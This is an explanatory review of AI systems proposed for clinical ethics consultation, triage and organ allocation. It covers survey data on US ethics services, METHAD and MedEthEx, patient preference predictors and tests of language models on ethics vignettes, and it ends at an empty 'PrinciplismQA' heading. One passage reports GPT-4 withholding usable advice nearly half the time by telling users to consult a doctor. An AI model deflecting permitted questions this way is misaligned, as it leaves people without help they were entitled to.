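# AI Systems in Clinical Ethics Consultation and Medical Triage: Proposals, Evidence and Safeguards

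## What ethics consultants, triage teams and organ allocation bodies decide

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service in which trained people help patients, families and staff resolve disagreements or doubts about how staff should treat a patient. Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit when a hospital cannot treat them all at once. Organ allocation follows standing rules that determine who on a waiting list gets the next donated organ. All three combine facts about patients with judgments about what matters. Researchers and companies have proposed software for each, from simple mortality scores to large language models (AI systems trained on text that answer written questions in ordinary language). Whether such software would help depends a good deal on what the people now doing the work decide.

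### Ethics consultation

A request for an ethics consultation can come from a nurse who thinks a dying patient is suffering needlessly, or from a daughter who disagrees with her brother about their mother's ventilator. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, drew a random sample of 600 US general hospitals, of which 462 took part. Every service that had handled a case in the past year accepted requests from anyone involved. Almost none needed the patient's permission, and only a quarter required anyone to notify the patient or the person deciding for the patient. In more than half of hospitals, however, patients and families never request a consultation.

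The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) sets out the standard method in its handbook, *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, whose third edition went out for review in draft in 2024. The consultant reads the medical record and any relevant policies, then talks to the people involved to learn the facts and what each of them wants. The consultant then identifies the ethically acceptable options, explains why they are acceptable, and helps the parties reach a plan they can accept, through mediation if necessary.

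In one of the draft's cases, a terminally ill patient who is fully able to decide for herself wants to stop life-sustaining treatment, but her family presses her to continue and she agrees to wait a while. ASBH regards both stopping now and waiting as acceptable. The consultant may explain to the family why the patient's values should govern, but should not push her either way, and ASBH admits that educating people can be hard to distinguish from unduly influencing them. If talking fails, the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it, here plainly the patient. When a patient has lost the capacity to decide, authority usually passes to a surrogate, often a relative. The surrogate is normally expected to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment.

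Many recommendations concern only the process, such as finding an absent relative or holding another family meeting. ASBH advises caution about naming a single right answer when several are acceptable. According to Fox and colleagues, services recommend one best course in 46% of cases, describe a range of acceptable ones in 50%, and recommend nothing specific in 4%. About 15% of services never name a single best course and 8% always do. Some of that spread is surely due to small caseloads, since a service with one case a year can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Still, anyone who plans to grade a program against "what an ethics consultant would say" should expect consultants to differ.

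Ethics consultation services also differ in how thoroughly they examine a case. About 93% often or always read the chart and 91% talk one-on-one with clinical staff, but only 70% talk one-on-one with the patient or family, and 63% directly observe the patient. About four in five consultations result in a note in the medical record.

The service is thin in most places. About 86% of US general hospitals have one, but the median service handled three cases in the past year and 14% handled none. The median was 32 in hospitals with 500 or more beds and just one in hospitals with fewer than 100, which make up half of all US general hospitals. The estimated national total did nearly double between the 2000 survey and the 2018 one, from 35,000 cases a year to 68,000, but almost all the growth came in hospitals with at least 400 beds. (These figures rest on what one well-placed informant per hospital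 reported, presumably from memory, so they are rough.)

Doctors and nurses make up nearly half of the people who do ethics consultations, and about 2% are described as ethicists. Only 8% have completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics, while 41% learned the work without formal supervision. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021), which used the same survey, found that just 5.9% of hospitals had anyone working full-time on ethics of any kind. In 71%, nobody was paid specifically for ethics work, once implausible answers were excluded. Informants complained most often of too little time, money and staff. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, however, the most common complaint was that too few people used the service, which casts some doubt on the idea that small hospitals mainly need more ethics advice to be available.

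Ethics consultants face little outside control. Fox points out in *One Letter Apart* (2026) that they generally need no licence. The main professional certificate dates from 2018, and its public directory listed 1,010 people in August 2026. By the national survey's estimate, about 27,000 people do consultations. In 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring them to have a mechanism for considering ethical issues, and most responded by forming a committee, according to *The Joint Commission’s Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate*. The Joint Commission's current rule, in *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires a process through which staff, patients and families can address ethical issues, but sets no minimum for staffing or training.

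Few hospitals have a formal process for evaluating their ethics consultation service, and the share with one fell from 28% to 19% between the two national surveys. The share is similarly low among children's hospitals. Kusterbeck reports that 17% have a formal way to collect feedback from the people who asked for help, based on a later survey of 104 pediatric ethics consultants. Ethics consultation is still relatively widely available in the United States. In Italy, only a few hospitals offer it, according to *The VALUE Study*.

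### Principlism, and a patient who refused

The best-known vocabulary for these disputes comes from principlism, the approach of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. It has four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including when sharing scarce care). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explains that each principle is binding but not absolute, and that none outranks the others in advance. When two conflict, someone has to judge which carries more weight in that case. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics*, a teaching page, adds that principles have content only when applied to the details of a case, so getting the facts right is part of the ethical work.

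Dax Cowart's case clearly shows the conflict between beneficence and autonomy. In 1973 a propane explosion in East Texas left Cowart with severe burns. The treatment was extremely painful and he asked his doctors to stop. Beneficence was a reason to continue, since he would probably have died without treatment, and autonomy was a reason to let him refuse. Winslade recounts in *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)* that physicians in Dallas and Galveston overrode him on the ground that he was not competent to decide. He survived with severe injuries, became a lawyer, and campaigned for patients' rights.

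Much in Cowart's case depended on whether he could understand and weigh his own situation. In *Why Dax's Case Still Matters*, Parsi and Winslade have no doubt that he could. They describe a capable patient's right to refuse even lifesaving treatment as axiomatic in bioethics today, though it seemed radical to some people in the early 1970s. The change came about because people gave autonomy more weight, not because of any discovery about burns.

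### Three kinds of triage

Emergency departments sort every patient who arrives. More than 70% of U.S. emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that runs from level I, for patients who need lifesaving care immediately, to level V, for patients who can safely wait and will need few or no tests. A triage nurse assigns the level using vital signs and judgment. The decision mostly determines the order in which patients are seen, since the department intends to see everyone.

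The nurse can under-triage a patient, by rating them as less urgent than they turn out to be, or over-triage them, by rating them as more urgent. Suppose 100 people arrive, 10 of them critically ill, and the nurse rates seven of those 10 and 20 of the other 90 as urgent. Three patients are then under-triaged and 20 over-triaged. Under-triage affects 30% of the critically ill, but it can sound tolerable when reported as 3% of all arrivals.

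In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) reviewed records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. They classified 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged, yet triage with the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Under-triaged patients may deteriorate while they wait, and over-triaged patients take up beds and staff that others need. A department can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but the records can't determine how much of that trade-off is acceptable.

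Intensive care admission decisions involve fewer patients but have more at stake. A doctor on a ward or in the emergency department requests a bed, and a critical care specialist judges whether the patient is sick enough to need intensive care, has a reasonable chance of recovering with it, and wants it. When beds are short, the specialist also considers who else might need the bed. In ordinary times, a patient who is refused still gets care on a ward, waits for a bed, or moves to another hospital.

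In a disaster or a bad pandemic, those alternatives can run out. Crisis standards of care are the rules for allocating beds, ventilators and staff when demand exceeds supply. Many such plans give the decision to a triage team instead of the treating doctors, so that no doctor has to be a patient's advocate and also turn that patient down. The team is typically a senior critical care doctor and a nurse, sometimes with an ethicist or administrator, and none of them is caring for the patients concerned. They rank patients by priority, often with the help of the SOFA score, which measures how badly six organ systems are failing on a scale of 0 to 24. The score predicts death better in some groups of patients than in others. The team reviews the ranking at set intervals, and under some plans it may move a ventilator from a patient who is not improving to one with better prospects.

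The evidence behind these arrangements is weak. A 21-member panel of the Society of Critical Care Medicine reviewed it for *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026). The panel made one conditional recommendation, to involve palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying. It made no recommendation on five other matters, including whether to use a formal triage tool when intensive care beds run short. The panel found too little evidence to say whether patients do better with or without such a tool.

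### Donated organs

Unlike a surge, the shortage of donor organs is permanent, so allocation bodies write their rules well ahead. In the United States, a computer applies these rules to rank the candidates for each organ from a deceased donor. The transplant team can accept or decline an offer for its patient, but it does not choose between that patient and candidates at other hospitals, because a committee decided in general terms how to rank them when it wrote the policy.

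The rules have to serve aims that pull apart. Take an invented case in which one liver would suit any of three people:

| Patient | Expected survival without the liver | Expected survival with it | Gain | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 5 years | 4 years 11 months | 2 weeks |
| B | 3 years | 12 years | 9 years | 1 year |
| C | 2 years | 8 years | 6 years | 3 years |

A rule based on urgency gives the liver to A, who will die within weeks without it. A rule based on transplant benefit, the extra survival expected from a transplant compared with staying on the waiting list, gives it to B. A rule based on waiting time gives it to C. Fairness also matters if C has a blood group for which compatible livers are rare. Being passed over today would then disadvantage C more than the others, because C's next chance may be years away. Actual formulas combine these aims in proportions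 that vary by organ and country.

### Predicting and weighing

Software could predict facts, such as whether a patient will survive, or weigh values, such as how much survival should count against time already spent waiting. Every survival figure in the liver table is a prediction, but choosing between A, B and C would require weighing values even if all the figures were perfect.

Predictions and value judgments need different kinds of checking. A prediction can be compared with what later happens, at least for patients who get the treatment in question, but the outcome doesn't show whether someone weighed values correctly. In 1973, a forecast that Dax Cowart would survive his burns would have been right, but it would not have settled whether to treat him against his will.

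Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a program predicts. One is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, a program gives five patients risks of death of 80%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The patients at 80% and 40% die and the other three live. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The program ranks five of them correctly and gets one wrong, because it gave a survivor a risk of 50% and a patient who died a risk of 40%. The AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

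Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a program is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients given a 40% risk of death will die. The five risks above add up to 2.0 expected deaths, and two patients died, so the totals match, though five patients are too few to establish good calibration. Halving every risk would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the expected deaths would fall to 1.0, half the number observed. That error may not matter for deciding whom to see first, but it matters a great deal when a rule withholds a ventilator from anyone whose risk of death exceeds a fixed figure, or when a family bases a decision on the number.

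Prediction also involves value judgments, because somebody has to choose what the program predicts and where the cutoff falls. In the emergency department study by Sax and colleagues, a group of five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses defined under-triage. Their main definition yields 176,131 under-triaged visits. The study also counted 57,794 visits, about a third as many, in a narrower class called "meaningful" undertriage. A patient whom the nurse put at level II and who needed invasive ventilation within an hour of arrival counts as under-triaged under the main definition but not the narrower one, perhaps because level II already brings fairly quick attention. Either definition is defensible, but a developer who built a program to minimise the narrower count would be training it to disregard this kind of miss, and a hospital could not detect that from the program's accuracy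 figure alone.

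## Prototype programs that advise on ethics cases or predict a patient's wishes

Researchers have written programs that try to weigh values as well as make predictions. Some advise on whether to treat a patient. Others, called preference predictors, estimate which treatment a patient who has lost the capacity to decide would have chosen. Almost all are prototypes that their developers have tested on written cases or survey answers, and the results did not affect anyone's care.

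### A program for one dilemma

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, described MedEthEx, a program that handles only cases in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program cannot recommend treating a patient by force, as Dax Cowart's doctors did.

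The user scores each action for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. In one of the paper's cases, a man with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure him, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, while trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −4, −4 and +3, which add up to −5. That total would favour trying again, but the ethicists say the worker should accept his refusal.

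Anderson and colleagues thought that giving each duty a fixed weight was too crude to capture how duties relate. They instead used inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules consistent with every example it is given. The man with the infection was one of four training cases. In another, a patient refuses a drug for mild viral symptoms because of a false rumour, and the worker should accept the refusal because so little is at stake. In the other two, the worker should try again. One involves a cancer patient who refuses life-extending chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer, and the other a man who refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because he is depressed.

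The program derived a rule from these four cases. The worker should challenge a refusal that is less than fully autonomous if accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. The dilemma has only 18 possible versions (three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a refusal that is or isn't fully autonomous), and the rule covers all of them. Under this rule, the worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the other nine.

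The rule is sensible and anyone can read it, but most of the difficulty is in judging the inputs. Someone has to decide whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous before the program can run, and Cowart and his doctors disagreed about whether his was. The answers treated as correct came from a book by two philosophers and from the project's own ethicist, so the program's agreement with "ethicists" is agreement with very few people. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that a system of this kind can learn a principle only where experts already agree. The dilemma does not involve justice, which they left for later work.

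### How METHAD turns a case into a number

METHAD (Medical Ethics Advisor) covers a much wider range of cases, from abortion to the withdrawal of life support. Meier, Hein and colleagues built it to advise on whether staff should carry out or continue a treatment, and they describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022).

The user fills in twenty inputs, starting with the patient's current health and what would probably happen without the treatment. The user then enters the expected gain in length and quality of life, the possible harms, the odds of each, and how much risk the patient is willing to take. A slider records whether the patient cares more about living longer or living better. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's decision-making capacity on a four-level scale from none to full, and enters whether the patient is of age. If capacity is impaired,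 the user also rates how closely an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) fits the present decision, and how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

These values enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which each node stands for something a person has named, such as "autonomy", and each connection has a positive or negative weight. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. At each step, a node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection and adds the products. An S-shaped function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. This repeats until the values settle. The final value of one output node represents the advice, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or higher counts as a recommendation to treat.

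Ethicists on the team chose the concepts and which ones to connect. A genetic algorithm set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose outputs come closest to the known answers, combines them into new sets, makes an occasional random change, and repeats this until the results stop improving.

To get known answers, Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published casebooks. The casebooks often suggested a solution, and where they did not, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought an ethics committee would most likely reach. The team also created variants of the cases by changing one value at a time, so that the algorithm could learn which inputs mattered.

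METHAD's developers left out justice because theories of fair distribution conflict, health systems follow different ones, and choosing one would have built a political assumption into the program. METHAD therefore considers one patient at a time and would not help decide which of three patients should get a liver.

An invented example shows the arithmetic, with the whole network shrunk to a single step. A treatment has an expected benefit of 0.9, and benefit has a weight of +2. The patient is fully competent and refuses, which counts as 1.0 with a weight of −3. The sum is

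0.9 × 2 + 1.0 × (−3) = −1.2

A common S-shaped function is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum. It turns −1.2 into 0.23, so the advice is not to treat. If training had given refusal a weight of only −1, the sum would be 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, the function would turn that into 0.69, and the advice would be to treat a competent patient against their will. The advice changes at a refusal weight of −1.8.

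METHAD made this mistake early on. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, its outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, traces the error to the training cases. Patients in those cases mostly wanted the treatment that was medically best for them, so there were too few cases in which benefit and autonomy conflicted. With the invented weights, the mistake can go unnoticed because it appears only when a patient refuses very beneficial treatment. If the benefit is only 0.4, a refusal weight of −1 still gives a sum of −0.2 and an output of 0.45, which is the right answer.

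The team fixed it by adding case variations in which autonomy is the deciding factor. This changed the weights, but no one added a rule that a competent patient's refusal is decisive. The program could presumably still give the wrong advice on a refusal unlike those in the training set.

### How well METHAD agrees with ethicists

Meier and colleagues trained the program, METHAD, on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third. They used three different splits and trained ten models on each. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Each test set held about 23 cases, so it agreed with them on roughly 17 and disagreed on roughly six.

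| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
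| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The program did best on refusals of treatment, the category that had caused the trouble, perhaps because of the added variations. The result for futile treatment is much less impressive, since chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. Three mental health cases are too few to support any conclusion. The scoring is also rough. An output of 0.55 counts as agreement when the ethicists' answer is 1.0, but an output of 0.45 counts as disagreement when their answer is 0.6.

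Even perfect agreement would only mean that METHAD reproduces the answers in casebooks and those of one institute's ethicists. A program that learns one answer per case learns a simplified version of consultants' work, since they often lay out several acceptable options.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so the advice would vary with whoever enters them. This seems right. According to the METHAD paper itself, outsiders often underestimate the quality of life of people with disabilities. A nurse who did so could enter too low an expected benefit for a treatment and lower the program's output without realising it. Meier and colleagues would have patients enter such values themselves where possible, but this doesn't help when a patient is unable to.

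Coin and Dubljević also object that the scale has no neutral midpoint, which they think tilts it towards intervention. Taken literally, this objection is minor, because few outputs will be exactly 0.5, and Meier and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for borderline results. Coin and Dubljević's concern that METHAD gives heavy weight to good and bad outcomes but leaves out fairness is more serious. The early error with competent refusals is what one would expect from a program in which outcomes outweigh everything else.

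Meier considers 75% far too low for clinical use and would leave real decisions to humans for now. The original paper suggests using METHAD to teach medical students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too small for an ethics committee. Teaching seems harmless enough, but informal guidance looks riskier because no committee would catch a mistake.

### BAIA, a design without test results

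METHAD requires each case to be entered as numbers, but a large language model can work from a description in ordinary words. *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)* (Dutta Roy, 2025) proposes an ethics adviser built from such models. The design is "agentic", meaning that the language models can call on other programs, including METHAD.

BAIA has four steps. First, the ethics team collects the medical facts, the patient's preferences and the family's circumstances, and interviews relatives and staff to get their stories. The system then looks for a similar past case. Next, it draws up a "mattering map" of what the patient and family care about most, and weighs the principles against one another. Finally, it runs what-if scenarios, such as continuing full treatment or moving to palliative care, and estimates how likely the various outcomes are. Ethics consultants already do much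 of this work, especially the interviews, so BAIA might save less labour than hoped.

Dutta Roy discusses two published cases. In one, the family of a 68-year-old man with a stroke and multiple organ failure wanted everything done, but his physician thought further treatment might be futile. The other concerns 22-month-old conjoined twins, one of whom depended on her sister's circulation and might not survive separation. The paper describes, largely in the future tense, what BAIA would do with each case. It includes no recommendation from working software and no comparison with a human consultant, so there is no evidence yet for its claims that BAIA would reduce staff distress and make decisions more consistent. Dutta Roy says the next step is to use BAIA on actual cases, but concedes that the results will be hard to validate because the correct answer is often hard to determine.

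### How often relatives guess right

Preference predictors have a narrower task than programs that advise on ethics cases. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would decide with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor addresses only the factual question, which relatives now answer from memory and often under great stress.

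Relatives acting as surrogates are wrong about a patient's wishes about a third of the time. BioEdge's *Entrusting Lives to a Computer Program* reports a review by the bioethicist David Wendler in which relatives and patients agreed in 68% of cases on whether to continue treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. These claims are consistent if relatives do well on easy cases and badly on hard ones. The choice of baseline matters a lot when judging a predictor, because one that is right 60% of the time does better than chance but worse than the average relative.

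Wendler also tried a simple rule, which assumes that people want life-saving treatment whenever they have at least a 1% chance of recovering their ability to reason. According to BioEdge, it matched patients' wishes 78.4% of the time. That was ten percentage points better than families did, although the rule used no information about the individual.

### Predicting from people like the patient

Annette Rid and Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about traits such as age, religion, education, health and general values, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would link the traits to the choices. Staff could then enter an incapacitated patient's traits and get a probability that the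 patient would want, say, a feeding tube.

Nobody had used machine learning to build a program that predicts a patient's wishes until *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second added the kind of information found in health records, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the most accurate reached 70.6%.

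The predictor was more accurate than the partners on the same people and the same question, which is a meaningful result. Still, its 70.6% accuracy is only a little above the 68% in Wendler's review, and it is below the 78.4% of his one-line rule, although the questions differed too much for a fair comparison. The participants were answering a survey about an imagined emergency. The paper concludes that such a predictor can improve surrogate decision-making, but the study measured only the accuracy of predictions, and no surrogate used one to make a decision.

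### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues want to predict a patient's wishes from material about that patient. They open with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might show that most young women of her background would not want it, while a program trained on S's own writing might show that she would.

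Developers would build the proposed Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further, on text by or about one person. That text could include emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of talks with doctors. People could also answer questionnaires about hypothetical treatments while they are well, or play games that make them trade one value against another. Developers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on, say, a shopping history. The P4 would estimate which treatment a patient would want, how strongly they would want it and how much say they would give their family.

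The P4 is still hypothetical. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), its proposers report that they have neither completed nor formally tested a detailed prototype. They are optimistic because of related work, such as a language model that was personalized with interviews and predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. It is unknown whether that accuracy would carry over to choices about ventilators.

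In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote scenarios about 50 invented patients who were incapacitated and needed an urgent treatment decision. They gave each patient five value profiles, in formats that included numerical rankings, written questionnaires and free-text narratives. Language models had to identify the treatment in question and then recommend for or against it based on the profile. The models identified the treatment correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios. Three experts rated the recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. Short free-text narratives, which resemble how people tend to talk about what they want, worked best.

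The profiles in this study contained people's wishes, so the models did not have to discover them. The models still scored lower on respecting those values than on the study's other measure. This should be a little worrying to anyone planning a P4, which would have to work out the values as well as apply them.

### Whether a correct guess is enough

The main philosophical objection to population-based predictors is that a decision about a patient should follow from that patient's own values, not from broad correlations with race, age or income (*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, 2026). Suppose a model predicts that a patient would refuse tube feeding because most women like her would. The prediction may be correct, but she might have had different reasons for refusing, or no view at all.

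The P4 is partly a reply to this, since its evidence would come from the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, are not satisfied. They argue that an accurate prediction could be right by pure chance, and that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying that person's own reasoning. In their view only another autonomous being can fully do this. (They later helped to develop the Swiss predictor, as Earp and colleagues point out with some amusement.)

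Earp and colleagues answer with an example. Grandpa does not want treatment if he is ever in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his faculties. Knowing this helps his family even if they don't know why he feels that way. A P4 might also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate. Meier warns that the justifications a language model gives may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. This matters less if the email exists, because the family can read it and judge it for themselves.

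The dispute is about the purpose of substituted judgment. If the purpose is to do what the patient would have chosen, reasons matter mainly because they help get the choice right, and a more accurate predictor is better. If the purpose is for somebody who knew the patient to think the decision through on their behalf, no level of accuracy is enough. The usual definition is closer to the first view. But many families would probably feel that something was missing if a program did the thinking, however well it performed in tests.

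Starke and Jox also doubt that keeping a relative in charge would help. They expect that few relatives would feel able to overrule a program once it had proved more accurate than them, especially since deferring to it would relieve them of a painful responsibility. Surrogates seem less worried. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 supported the idea, though a main theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

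### Unstable answers and poor data

Other objections are technical. Language models sometimes give opposite answers when a question is reworded. Starke and Jox remark that a relative whose view on life support changed with the phrasing of the question would not remain the surrogate for long. They also fear that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the majority view in its original training data and present it to the family in the patient's favourite expressions.

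Earp and colleagues reply that humans are sensitive to framing too, that developers can combine answers to many differently worded prompts, and that the choice of fine-tuning method affects how far the personal data prevail. These replies are plausible but untested for the P4. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, gives some support to the concern about default views. It found that language models differ both in the values they lean towards by default and in how much their advice changes when a patient states a preference. Researchers could settle the objection about framing by putting one patient's question to the program in twenty different wordings and counting how often the answer changes.

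Finding suitable data is a harder problem, because people curate what they post online and few were thinking about resuscitation when they posted it. Earp and colleagues concede this but note that people also present a polished version of themselves in formal planning talks with a doctor. They prefer to use interviews, questionnaires and health records where these exist, and would exclude social media if the patient wished. To protect privacy, they suggest running the model on a local machine and asking people's permission while they are still competent.

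*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that health records often contain too little about what marginalized patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which the paper attributes to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A program trained on these orders would treat mistrust of hospitals as a wish for more treatment.

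Developers must also choose what to predict. A team that set out to build a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that this choice quickly became tricky. The program could predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after talking, or whether staff would attempt resuscitation. Only the patient's own wish fits substituted judgment, and it is also the hardest to find in a record.

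### Checking a prediction about someone who cannot answer

Later events rarely show whether a prediction of someone's wishes was right. An incapacitated patient can't confirm it, and may die if staff withhold treatment. Illness may change a patient who recovers, so their later opinion is uncertain evidence of what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues acknowledge these problems and propose a method long used to test relatives' predictions, in which researchers give competent people hypothetical scenarios, record their choices, and see who or what predicts those choices best. Where possible, researchers would also follow people who are close to losing capacity.

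This is a fair way to compare a program with a spouse, but it assumes that people choose in a crisis as they do on a questionnaire, and that their wishes do not change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Such changes limit any method, including an advance directive. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) adds that existing models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, which matter a great deal in neurological intensive care, where families must decide quickly after a severe brain injury.

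There is also disagreement about how accurate a predictor needs to be. In 2024 Earp and colleagues said it would only have to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they put at around chance. Critics replied that such a small gain would not justify the cost, the privacy risks and the time people would spend on building a digital copy of themselves. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whom Earp and colleagues quote, think a program used to settle disputes among relatives should be demonstrably better than the relatives at predicting the patient's wishes. That seems the right test for S, whose husband and parents disagree. But when a patient has no relatives or friends, the alternative is to decide without any information about their wishes, so even a predictor no better than the average relative might be worth having.

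### Pilots with real patients

The experts interviewed for Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* said that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate as of October 2025. Researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad was taking the first steps towards a pilot at Harborview Medical Center, a public hospital in Seattle.

Research on asking patients directly has moved faster. Northeastern University (2026) reported a pilot study in which an AI voice assistant held structured conversations with older emergency patients about their end-of-life wishes. The assistant recorded what patients said and made no predictions. Of the 55 participants, 49 completed the conversation, and most were satisfied with it.

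Prediction could be added to a conversation like this. Several commentators on the P4 have suggested using it to draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still competent. This avoids much of the difficulty of checking predictions, because the person can say whether they are right. It would not help someone like S, who collapsed at 26 and had probably seen no reason to have the conversation.

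## Tests of language models on written ethics cases

Since 2023, researchers have put thousands of ethics questions to general-purpose language models, mostly as vignettes (short written cases). The results appear to conflict. ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on one test, but agreed with a panel of doctors on only 27 of 44 cases in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how each team defined a good answer.

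### Early tests of GPT-4

In the first studies, people mostly rated how good the models' answers seemed. Lahat, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Generative Pretrained Transformers (GPT) in Clinical Decision-Making*, had eight hospital doctors rate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 176 questions on emergency medicine, internal medicine and ethics. The ethics answers got the highest ratings. GPT-4 averaged 4.5 out of 5 for completeness on ethics, against 4.2 on emergency medicine. One fairly easy question was whether to give a placebo to a patient who insists on unnecessary treatment. GPT-4 correctly answered that doing so without the patient's consent is deceptive and generally unethical.

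In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on harder cases, from euthanasia to organ transplantation. When asked a plain question, GPT-4 failed to give usable advice nearly half the time because it tended to tell the user to consult a doctor, so the team reworked its prompts until it gave usable answers. A clinician and an ethicist then judged that 86% of the answers respected all four principles. The figure was only 60% for organ transplantation and for public resources, but there were just four or five cases of each type, so this presumably means three out of five. The criterion is odd because the principles conflict in a dilemma, and it isn't obvious how an answer could fully satisfy all four.

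Ethicists were less impressed than doctors. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Balas and colleagues had six ethicists assess GPT-4's answers to eight complex vignettes and reported limitations in its nuanced, context-sensitive reasoning.

ChatGPT scored 43 out of 44 on a test of honesty for doctors. *Meet your new medical ethicist* (Sokol, 2025) describes the test's 22 real-life scenarios about telling the truth, for which six professors of medical ethics, all of them also doctors, chose the best and worst responses. ChatGPT did better than the average third-year medical student or medico-legal adviser, according to *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (Sokol, 2026). A test like this needs scenarios with a defensible best and worst answer, which rules out many of the cases that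 reach an ethics committee.

People also seem to like the advice. Outside medicine, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) asked people to choose between ethical advice from a human and from an AI. Online participants chose the AI's advice 311 times out of 517. A group of ethics scholars, decision researchers and clergy chose it 61 times out of 110, which is too close to half to count as a preference.

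### PrinciplismQA

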